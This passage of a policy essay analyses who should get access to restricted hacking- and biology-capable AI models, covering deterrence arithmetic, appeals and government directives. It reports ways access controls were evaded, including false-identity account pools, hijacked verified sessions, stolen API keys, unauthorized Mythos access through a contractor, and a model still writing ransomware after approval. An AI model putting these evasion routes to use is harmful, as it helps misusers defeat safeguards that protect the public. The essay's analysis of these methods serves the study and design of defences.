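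The gap is less clear for general models, which help with planning and troubleshooting as well as design. Anthropic thinks a gap exists because its tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many months the gap will last. Laboratory work also limits how much any model can help. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of computer-based biosecurity tasks, though, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

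### Preventing harm or buying time

Open-weight models make a gate pointless only if its purpose is to prevent harm permanently. That would require open-weight models to stay below the dangerous level until something else removed the danger, and a lag of 6 to 10 months is far too short.

A gate meant to give defenders a head start works if free models take longer to catch up than defenders take to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair installed. Suppose those steps take one, three and two months, or six in total. If free models lag by eight months, defenders finish two months before attackers have an equally good model, but if the lag is four months, attackers have two months to use the flaw. If free models always stay eight months behind, defenders get a new eight-month head start with each generation of models.

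Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* defends restricting Mythos on these grounds, while accepting that the restriction "only buys time". It notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by training on those models' answers. Restricting access may therefore also lengthen the Chinese companies' lag a little.

The weak point is that defenders may not use the time. Anthropic's public ledger showed 217 repairs by 2 November, or about 30 a month since April. At that rate, the other 5,059 flaws would take more than 13 years to repair. The rate should rise, because maintainers have had little time to work on the newest flaws. The ledger also leaves out most of the partners' own repairs. But an eight-month head start does little for a maintainer with a backlog of several years. Once a patch is out, users also need to install it quickly, because attackers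 can sometimes work out an exploit by studying the patch. A hospital that installs updates slowly may then be worse off than before anyone found the flaw.

Just Security argues that delaying access works unusually well for hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it to exploit them. In biology, a model that helps design a virus doesn't produce a tested vaccine as quickly, so a delay would probably have to last years to be useful. Access restrictions there have to prevent more of the misuse, with help from controls that work regardless of which model someone used. Chan and colleagues point to the screening of DNA orders, which is similar to Howard's idea of securing laboratories, although screening may miss AI-designed sequences.

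### Why gatekeepers want both

Supporters of eligibility criteria want to keep filters too. They argue that choosing some users lets the filter stay strict for everybody else. Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to "known good actors". It also offers trusted access to biologists whose virology or toxicology work the ordinary filter still blocks.

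The earlier example of 1,000 identical requests shows the advantage of checking senders. Suppose a check approves the senders of 800 of the 990 lawful requests and 1 of the 10 harmful ones. If the company answers those 801 requests and blocks the rest, it refuses 190 lawful requests, compared with 990 if it blocked everything, and answers 1 harmful request, compared with 10 if it answered everything. A filter that looks only at the text can't do this because the requests are identical. This is the best argument against universal filtering, although the numbers are invented and the result depends on a check that catches most attackers.

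The reply is weaker for requests that a better filter could tell apart. The students in the defence competition shouldn't need approval to secure their own servers. Once specialists can get access another way, they stop complaining about the ordinary filter, and the company has less reason to fix it. A company should therefore show that it has tried to make the filter more precise before it asks a group of users to apply for access.

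Filters already take some account of who is asking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Two people could then send the same words and get different answers, although neither has applied for access. This may be a sensible way to reduce errors, but it still selects people, and users can't try to meet criteria that the company hasn't published.

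## Whether eligibility rules stop determined misusers

Checking who sends a request improves on a filter only if the check catches most attackers. Attackers will look for ways around it, and whether they go on to evade it depends on how difficult or expensive that is and how much they value access.

### When a requirement deters misusers but not honest users

A requirement separates honest applicants from misusers when only honest applicants find access worth the burden of meeting it. A flat fee rarely does this, because a gang can pay more than a hospital. The requirement has to be a greater burden for misusers than for honest applicants.

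An identity check may not deter a determined misuser, even though the misuser has to obtain a false passport while an honest tester can show a real one in ten minutes. If a misuser expects to gain $50,000 from the model and can get round the check for $500, they still come out $49,500 ahead, so the check alone would not deter them.

Now suppose the company and the police also catch 30% of misusers, and that being caught costs a misuser the equivalent of $200,000 in fines, lost earnings and prison time. The expected penalty is $60,000, bringing the total expected cost to $60,500. A misuser who thinks only about money will stay away, even if they could keep the $50,000 after a conviction. An honest tester who earns an extra $5,000 a year from access will still apply. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation costing them $10,000 adds only $10 to their expected cost.

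The 30% has to be the chance of catching the person, because closing an account is a much smaller penalty. If the company closes the account before the misuser has gained anything, the misuser can buy another identity and try again. With a 70% chance of success each time, succeeding takes 1.4 attempts on average and costs about $700. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and that the operator was back within days.

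Deterrence also weakens as the gain rises. With the same 30% chance of detection, deterring someone who expects to gain $500,000 would take a penalty of nearly $1.7 million.

Deterrence fails almost completely against states. Officers of a foreign intelligence service don't expect to be arrested, so the $200,000 penalty drops out and their expected cost falls back to $500. Their government can also issue genuine passports in false names. People who expect to die in an attack, or who would accept life in prison for it, ignore the penalty too. Monitoring can still stop them if it catches them in time, but at a 30% detection rate, 70% of them get through.

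### False identities and front organisations

Identity criteria are the most vulnerable to false and borrowed identities. Anthropic found services that opened thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen payment cards. One Russian-speaking group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. Inspecting the documents more closely wouldn't help there, because the passport and the face are both real. A hardware key tied to the account helps more. If the real owner sells the account and hands over the key, the best remaining clue is a mismatch between the work the owner declared and the buyer's requests, which the company can spot only if it keeps records.

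Front organisations pose the same problem for institutional criteria. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to it. This was ordinary access, though, and a trusted access programme requires much more than a registered company.

The most useful requirements are those that an honest firm meets in the normal course of business. Most of Anthropic's Red Team requirements for small testing firms are like this. An honest firm can gather the paperwork in an afternoon, while a front might have to spend $100,000 on staff and a plausible client. That expense would deter someone who hopes to gain $50,000, but it wouldn't deter a government, and a front that does real testing could earn the money back. Tracing the firm's owners and phoning its client directly make the pretence harder to maintain.

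A competence test doesn't stop skilled misusers, because they can pass it. Anthropic describes an attacker, thought to be linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A programme that accepts bounty payments as evidence of good conduct might have counted both in the attacker's favour. In a separate espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, two of the operators were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company, and both would probably do well in a hacking exam.

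### Stolen and shared accounts

Someone who takes over an approved account doesn't have to meet the eligibility criteria. Institutional accounts are the most exposed because organisations have many staff and often store API keys in their software. Anthropic reports that one politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and that attackers linked to ShinyHunters used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

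If that key had expired after seven days, the attackers would have lost it about two weeks sooner, unless they could also steal its replacement. Anthropic now requires organisations that use its developer console for the two upper tiers to turn API keys off, and the Defense tier will stop accepting them on 15 December. Managed devices add another barrier, because someone with a stolen password still lacks the approved laptop. They also make it harder for an employee to lend access to a friend.

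Seat limits reduce the number of people who could lose or lend their access. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting an outsider in. An organisation with 1,000 users has a 63% chance of at least one leak, compared with about 7% for 75 users and 2.5% for 25. But a programme with 40 organisations of 75 users each has a 95% chance of a leak somewhere. A company that keeps admitting organisations therefore has to plan for leaks, even if it gives each one only a few seats.

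### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they combined the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

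Glasswing's criteria for choosing partners were irrelevant because these people never applied. They gained access through a supplier, and vetting only customers leaves that route open.

The group reportedly used Mythos only for harmless tasks. It still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, so Anthropic's monitoring had apparently not ended that access. A criminal group could have done a lot of damage in two weeks.

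*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who said a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That risk is real, although this leak came through a contractor. Lindner also assumes that China already has access, but the only evidence he offers is how easy this breach was.

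The remedy is to hold suppliers to the rules for the highest tier, with named users, managed devices, records of use, and access only to what the job requires. Criminals are already looking for weak suppliers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that stole API keys from one AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed.

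### Resale to people nobody checked

An approved customer can also build a product on the model and sell it to people the AI company has never vetted. Institutional criteria are again the most exposed, because the company checks only the seller. The covert platform for virologists served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions, and hid their conversations by using a service with zero data retention. Another reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft a full grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, and none of them used Mythos.

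Anthropic can remove an organisation from its cybersecurity programme if the organisation serves customers without approval, but it can enforce this rule only if it can see how people use the model. Organisations that already have an exemption from Anthropic's record-keeping for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention. An organisation that secretly resold access under that exemption would be hard to catch.

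Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could narrow this gap. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. They were not yet generally available when Anthropic updated its programme rules in October.

### Approved people who turn

Background checks examine a person's past, so they are most likely to miss someone who becomes a threat after passing or whose problems never reached the investigators. The best-known example is Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, he acted alone.

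CBS News' *Panel* reports the findings of a court-ordered review of how Ivins kept his access. He left his psychiatric history off the annual medical forms, which relied on self-disclosure. He named a psychiatrist on other forms and signed waivers of his medical privacy, but investigators never interviewed her or read her records. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw him deteriorate and did not report it. The reviewers had the benefit of hindsight, and most people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, but investigators could easily have followed up on what Ivins told them.

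Scientists have questioned the case against Ivins. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. According to the Associated Press (2011), the scientists found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but weaker than investigators had stated.

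Many other people could have reached the spores. ProPublica describes two 2002 security reviews that found any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with enough anthrax to grow more. New staff had started work with dangerous germs before their background checks were finished. The FBI says it ruled out as many as 419 other people who might have had access. Even if one of them was responsible, the case still shows the risk of trusting people because they work at a respected institution.

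The laboratory now requires regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening for staff who enter its containment suites. An AI company can't screen its users this way, but their employers can watch for warning signs, and seat limits give each manager fewer people to watch. Retained records matter even more because copying a model's answer, unlike taking a sample from a freezer, leaves nothing missing, so the saved conversation may be the only evidence.

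### How much criminal money banks' checks stop

Banks have run customer checks for decades, but the checks appear to stop little criminal money. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's figures that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Ledger Insights cites United Nations statistics, based on 2009 data, which imply that about 99.8% of criminal proceeds get through. These estimates are rough because nobody knows the true size of the criminal economy, but even if authorities intercept ten times as much as Pol estimates, about 99% still gets through.

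If the misuser in the earlier example faced only a 0.1% chance of the $200,000 penalty, the expected cost of misuse would be $700. However, the share of money that authorities intercept doesn't measure a criminal's chance of punishment or everything the checks achieve. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who found no evidence that money laundering has declined or become harder, but did find that banks' reports of suspicious transactions frequently help investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals. Identity records at AI companies could likewise help the police after an attack, which is useful against a fraudster but too late to prevent an epidemic.

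Nazzari and Reuter also blame poor enforcement. The United States left lawyers and estate agents out of parts of the anti-money-laundering system, and regulators have fined almost every large American and western European bank for violations. Launderers can be profitable customers, which gives banks a reason not to examine them closely.

AI companies have some advantages over banks. A launderer can choose among thousands of banks, while only a few companies offer the strongest models, and those companies can read their users' requests. But like banks, they profit from admitting customers. They may also get fewer chances to catch someone, because a launderer has to keep moving money while a misuser may need only one answer. The banking record is therefore strong evidence against relying on identity checks alone, but weaker evidence against combining them with close monitoring.

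### What AI companies have published about misuse

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts across the company's whole service from January to June 2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many users it has removed from its access programmes. The total is a poor guide to the number of people involved, because one group can hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved to another pool after the ban.

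In the same investigation, which covered December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers without permission. This is the most encouraging evidence, but Fable had been available only since June, and Anthropic can't count misuse it failed to detect. Misuse by an approved penetration tester would be especially easy to miss, because the tester's lawful work looks like an attack.

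Helton, an approved user, writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic's verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that Opus 4.7 would still write ransomware after approval. This is one person's experience, from before Anthropic rebuilt the programme in October.

Strong safeguards can also push misusers to other models. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Safeguards still reduce harm if the alternatives are less capable, but not if a rival offers an equally capable model with looser checks.

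### Which misusers each criterion is likely to stop

The table gives a judgement about each criterion on its own, without monitoring unless stated.

| Misuser | Institutional criteria | Competence criteria | Identity and vetting criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist acting alone | Stop almost all | Stop those without the skill | Stop most, who won't risk using their own name |
| Banned user trying to return | Stop most | Stop few | Make each return slower and more expensive |
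| Skilled criminal seeking money | Stop most applications, but not the theft of an approved account | Stop almost none | Work only with a real chance of punishment |
| Approved insider who turns | Help if colleagues notice and report it | Stop almost none | Work only if checks continue after admission |
| Foreign intelligence service | Cause some delay | Stop almost none | Stop almost none |
| Loner indifferent to punishment | Stop those outside approved institutions | Stop those without the skill | Stop those whose records contain a warning |

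The misusers who are easiest to stop are often not the ones who would do the most harm. In the earlier example of a moderate check, all 20 misusers were equally dangerous, so stopping 18 of them prevented 90% of the harm. Suppose instead that 18 are fraudsters who would each do $100,000 of extra harm, and two work for a hostile state and would each do $50 million. A check that stops every fraudster but neither state operative catches 90% of misusers and prevents less than 2% of the harm. Catching one state operative and no fraudsters would prevent 49%.

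## Whom eligibility rules exclude and whether they can appeal

An eligibility check can miss a hostile state's operatives and still reject thousands of harmless people. People who call such a rejection unfair may mean any of three things.

### Three complaints about fairness

An eligibility criterion may be a poor indicator of risk. For example, living in a country where a company doesn't offer its programme is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

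Even a criterion that tracks risk may burden some people far more than others. A hardware security key makes an account harder to steal wherever its owner lives, but a $100 key might cost one freelancer an hour's pay and another a week's.

An eligibility procedure can be unfair even when the criterion is sensible and easy to meet. For example, if software misreads a genuine passport and nobody at the company can correct the error, the applicant loses access for no good reason.

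A rule can have one of these problems without the others, so the remedies differ. An appeal wouldn't help the person in the unserved country, because the reviewer would only confirm where they live. A subsidy would pay for the freelancer's key but wouldn't fix the misread passport.

### Four applicants

Four hypothetical applicants want access to a hacking model. The first is a bug hunter with a long record of accepted reports who works alone in a country where no company offers access. The second is a security testing firm that has been in business for two years and has eight employees, two of whom hold offensive security certificates. The third is a rural hospital with one general IT worker and no security team. The fourth is a member of a large bank's red team who is furious about a missed promotion and plans to sell criminals a way into the bank's payment system.

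The table judges each type of criterion on its own and ignores regional limits.

| Applicant | Institutional criteria | Competence criteria | Identity and vetting criteria | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter | Refuse, because there is no organisation to apply through | Admit on past work | Admit, if the company can check local documents | Admit |
| Eight-person testing firm | Too small for a scheme like Glasswing, but eligible for Anthropic's Red Team tier | Admit | Admit | Admit |
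| Rural hospital | Admit as an infrastructure operator | Refuse, because nobody there could pass | Admit | Admit under supervision |
| Disaffected bank employee | Admit, because the bank qualifies | Admit | Admit, with a genuine passport, a clean record and a plausible purpose | Refuse |

Institutional criteria wrongly exclude the bug hunter, and competence criteria wrongly exclude the hospital. Identity criteria admit the hospital without checking whether its IT worker can stop an AI agent from crashing old equipment. All three types of criteria admit the bank employee, who is the only one of the four who intends harm.

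Combining the criteria doesn't solve this. Requiring all three would admit the testing firm and the bank employee if the institutional rules were as open to small firms as Anthropic's are. Accepting any one would admit everybody.

The bank employee also has to do the least to get access. The bank applies, pays, and supplies the laptop and security key. Anthropic's programme allows an approved organisation to add people from its named team without a new application. The bank has to declare that it runs background checks, but the employee's check may have been done before the grievance arose.

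This doesn't make bank employees riskier than freelancers, since most are honest and a bank has managers and records that might expose the plan. But getting through the application easily is poor evidence of good intent, and catching this employee depends on what the bank and the AI company notice once the employee has access.

### Where people can apply and what it costs

OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions, and says on its support page that it can't approve accounts elsewhere under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. The bug hunter's application would therefore fail before anyone looked at the accepted reports.

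People who live in a served region can still fail the identity check. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a Russian citizen who has lived in Estonia since birth describes trying to verify an Estonian residence permit. The system repeatedly showed an error saying it couldn't verify the photos, whatever the lighting or angle. That error suggests trouble reading the card rather than a decision about nationality, but either problem would mostly affect people who hold residence permits instead of local passports.

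OpenAI checks applicants' identity after they have bought a plan and a security key, so they spend the money before learning whether they qualify. One applicant had already paid for a $100 plan and a €94 key. OpenAI could reduce this burden by checking identity first and asking for the key just before it turns on access.

Anthropic's lowest tier costs less to enter, although subscribers to the cheapest plan must buy extra usage credits to run Mythos models. The evidence required for the upper tiers makes them more expensive. Certifying the two testers a small firm needs would cost about $3,400 at OffSec's current price, excluding training. An established firm probably has certified staff already, but a new firm in a poor country may not be able to afford the exams.

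Paying doesn't move most individuals out of the lower tiers at OpenAI or Anthropic, where safeguards still block most offensive work. Anthropic also limits organisations on its Team plan to Defense Access, so the eight-person firm would need an Enterprise or developer account to apply for broader access.

In biology, eligibility rules often exclude people without an institutional affiliation. Carter and Butchello point out that GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, requires an institutional email address. Feldman and colleagues argue that biologists need an institution for their laboratory work anyway. That argument doesn't apply to hacking, because a bug hunter can do the whole job on a laptop.

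### Firms and governments outside the United States

Leicht wrote in May 2026 that when Anthropic announced Glasswing, security firms and allied governments found a small selection of American corporations on the partner list. Leicht expected access to narrow further for three reasons. Developers will tighten their checks because they fear misuse and because rivals copy models by training on the models' answers. The US government may use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. Computing power is scarce, so serving one more customer on a frontier model leaves less for the others.

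Limited computing power is the most difficult problem for anyone designing better criteria, because it has nothing to do with risk. A Brazilian bank could pass every check and still lose its place to an American bank that pays more or has political connections in Washington.

Access has widened since then, partly through Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing, but unevenly. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. The same month, OpenAI promised to approve every verified American government body for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. A verified county government in Ohio gets approval under that policy, while Ukraine got it through a separate arrangement that a consul general announced on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Other governments can apply, but OpenAI doesn't appear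 to have promised to approve them all.

Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap energy for new data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access. A company that broke its guarantee would be left with an expensive data centre and no power. This could help a country with spare electricity but would do little for a poor country with an unreliable grid.

### Approvals, refusals and waiting times

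*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it refuses, what types of applicant they are, or which countries they come from. Without the number of applications, the 2,000 approvals show little about exclusion. The refusal rate would be about 5% if 2,100 organisations had applied and 90% if 20,000 had.

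Anthropic publishes target times for its decisions but not how long they take. It aims to take about a week to decide on applications to serve clients. High demand has delayed its Red Team reviews. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting. OpenAI gives no timetable and says only that the identity check may be quick while the rest of the review takes longer.

Refusal counts alone wouldn't show how many refusals were mistakes. To estimate that, a company could have experienced staff re-examine 200 refused applications chosen at random. If 60 of them deserved approval, roughly 24% to 36% of all the company's refusals were probably wrong. The company could then check whether mistakes were more common among, say, foreign applicants or small firms.

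### What happens after a refusal

OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification, grant access themselves, or explain which checks led to the result. The system allows some applicants to try again.

A security researcher describes the effect in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. Persona, the outside service that checks identity documents, accepted the researcher's ID, but OpenAI's system still reported that it couldn't verify the identity or that the account was ineligible. An OpenAI representative replied that the programme didn't support retries or appeals. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly, and a teammate passed OpenAI's check after a few tries on different devices.

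If that account is accurate, something other than the researcher's trustworthiness probably affected the result, because changing devices doesn't make anyone more trustworthy. These complaints show ways the system can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people who pass without trouble rarely start forum threads about it.

People who already have access can lose it through a technical fault, as happened with OpenAI's verification process in August. On 19 August, users in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared without warning. OpenAI said a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again. Several users reported that the new check rejected them and that they could no longer start it after three failures. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed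 technical issue* (2026), one user describes having had access for more than a month, reapplying on OpenAI's instructions and being found ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the user's earlier result.

OpenAI has apologised and called the fault its own error. The fault may have approved people who should never have qualified, in which case some of the later refusals were correct, or it may have damaged the records of people who did qualify. The users couldn't find out which had happened to them, so they didn't know whether to look for better evidence, wait for a repair or give up.

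Anthropic gives refused applicants more help. It publishes the evidence each tier requires and lets them reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it is different from appealing. If the reviewer misread a valid certificate, the firm has to submit the same document again and hope it is read correctly.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to refuse some eligible applicants by mistake, and it linked to an appeal form. The October rules for the merged programme let refused applicants reapply instead. They also let Anthropic review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

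A company needs to be able to cut off a suspected attacker within minutes. That justifies suspending access before hearing the user's side, but not refusing to hear it afterward. American law lets laboratory workers appeal when the government refuses or revokes their access to dangerous pathogens, which are at least as hazardous as a hacking model.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reason to be careful about explaining refusals. Suppose a fraudster applies with an edited passport, a phone number from a banned account and an address that 40 other applicants have used. If the company named one fault after each refusal, the fraudster could fix all three and get through on the fourth attempt. Without explanations, the fraudster might have to build a new identity each time.

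Secrecy can hurt honest applicants more than professional criminals. A criminal with twenty false identities can change one detail at a time and work out which details lead to a refusal, while an honest person has only one identity and nothing to compare it with. Refused users on OpenAI's forum swap theories instead, such as that the system rejects new accounts or that applying through the wrong route causes a permanent block.

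American banking law requires or forbids disclosure depending on what it would reveal. A lender that refuses someone credit generally has to give the main reasons, at least on request, even though some applicants are fraudsters. But a bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering must not tell the customer about the report.

AI companies could make a similar distinction. They could tell applicants that a photo was unreadable, that their region isn't served or that they need another certificate, since these reasons reveal very little that would help an attacker. They could describe the remaining refusals only as "security concerns", so that a fraudster would learn that something looked suspicious but not what.

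### Correcting wrongful refusals

Carter and Butchello want organisations that host biological AI tools to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied" criteria, so that legitimate users can qualify even if their circumstances are unusual. Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic has already published much of its own. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer, so an applicant can't easily tell what evidence would help.

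The best reason for an independent review is that published criteria don't help applicants when the company applies them wrongly. The earlier example of the moderate check illustrates when reviews are worth their cost. The check rejected 4,999 legitimate applicants and 18 misusers, and each legitimate user's access was worth $1,000. Suppose every rejected applicant appeals, each review costs $100, and the reviewer restores 60% of the legitimate applicants but also admits 2 of the misusers. The reviews would cost about $500,000 and restore about $3 million of benefit, so they would be worthwhile unless each misuser admitted would do more than about $1.25 million of harm.

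Appeals therefore make sense for lower tiers even if the reviewer makes some mistakes. For a tier where one person's misuse could cause $10 million of damage, the company would need a far more accurate reviewer or another way to help the people it refuses.

The reviewer should also consider the interests of people who can't appeal. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier objects that Anthropic alone decides which parts of critical infrastructure get defended first, while people who had no say suffer the consequences of what it misses. A hospital that is refused access can complain, but its patients probably won't know that it applied. An outside reviewer may also weigh the harms of wrongly admitting and wrongly excluding applicants more evenly than the company does.

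Sponsorship could help independent researchers who otherwise have nobody to vouch for them. A bug bounty platform could vouch for a hacker whose reports it has handled for years, much as Feldman and colleagues propose letting universities vouch for outside biologists. But newcomers would still struggle to find a sponsor, and sponsors could charge fees or favour their friends.

Supervised access suits the rural hospital best. OpenAI's partners can use its restricted models on a customer's behalf without handing them over, under safeguards that can include logging, human oversight and a defined scope for the tests. The price may still exclude the hospital. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits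 $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. It includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American group that shares information about cyber threats and whose members include public hospitals. American organisations will get the subsidies first, according to Fadilpašić, so a similar hospital in Kenya may have to wait.

People who don't qualify for full access can still be given limited access, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures. According to Carter and Butchello, anyone can use a version of it on DeepMind's servers, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model.

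A bug bounty platform could offer independent hunters something similar by hosting a hacking model that can reach only systems whose owners have invited attacks. The platform could log every test and stop any that went outside the rules. Anthropic's programme doesn't yet allow this, because the hunters would prompt the model themselves.

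## Whether companies or governments should choose the users

Anthropic writes the rules of its programme, so it can allow or forbid a hosted service for bug hunters. In 2026 the US government also decided who could use the company's models, in one case with immediate effect. People who distrust both could rely on an independent accrediting body instead.

### What each could bring to the decision

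An AI company knows its model best. Its staff can test what each safeguard blocks, read records of how approved users behave, and change a bad rule the same day. The company also bears some of the consequences of choosing badly, through lawsuits and lost customers.

Governments know more about applicants than AI companies do. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking firm is a front for a foreign army, which a company couldn't learn from a business register. A government can also prosecute applicants who lie, and it can bind every AI company to the same rule so that a rejected applicant can't try a laxer company. It is also supposed to represent people who never applied but could be harmed, such as hospital patients, though few elections will be decided by who got access to a hacking model.

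An accrediting body would start with less information than a company or a government, but it would earn nothing from admitting a big customer and would have no trade disputes in which to bargain with access.

### Whether AI companies pick winners

By June, when Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers, organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor that gained access might build products that its competitors couldn't match.

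AI companies have conflicts of interest when they choose who gets access. Google and Microsoft, both launch partners in Glasswing, have also invested in Anthropic. Any sensible list would include both, since billions of people use their software, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic decided less obvious cases. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer security tools, so a security firm may be applying to a competitor for access.

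The charge that the companies profit from scarcity is weaker. A company that restricts a model loses sales, and it gains only if scarcity raises the price or the company's prestige. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and within weeks of launching Glasswing it wanted to admit more organisations. A company might do that to protect more software or to win more customers, but not to keep the model scarce. The prestige motive is harder to dismiss, because both companies were considering selling shares to the public and a model too dangerous to release is good advertising to investors.

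Commercial pressure probably leads companies to favour investors and large customers over small, unprofitable applicants. A company could easily reduce this bias by keeping its sales staff out of application reviews and disclosing which approved organisations are its investors, suppliers or major customers.

### The White House objects to a wider Glasswing

In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan would have added about 70 companies, bringing the total to about 120. Officials objected because of security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply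 that "compute is not a constraint".

The public evidence for this episode comes mostly from anonymous officials. Anthropic added some 150 organisations about five weeks later, so the objection at most delayed the expansion. A shortage of computing power is unrelated to whether the new users were trustworthy. The government had also recently fallen out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software, so outsiders had reason to doubt even a sound objection.

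### The executive order on trusted partners

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced that expansion, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else, and the two jointly select "trusted partners" for early access.

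The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Helping such organisations is one of the better arguments for government involvement, because many people depend on them but they bring an AI company little revenue.

However, the order contains no criteria for trusted partners and creates no rights that a rejected organisation could enforce in court. It also provides that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later the government required a licence under a different law.

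### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring any foreign national, anywhere in the world, from using either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagree about why this happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on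 AI, said Anthropic had refused to patch the jailbreak.

Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts can't both be true and that nothing public shows which one is. Mozilla had something to lose from the shutdown, since it had fixed 271 bugs in one Firefox release with help from Mythos Preview. But the complaint about procedure doesn't depend on Mozilla's interests, because the government published no technical finding and no threshold that the model had crossed, and it offered no independent review.

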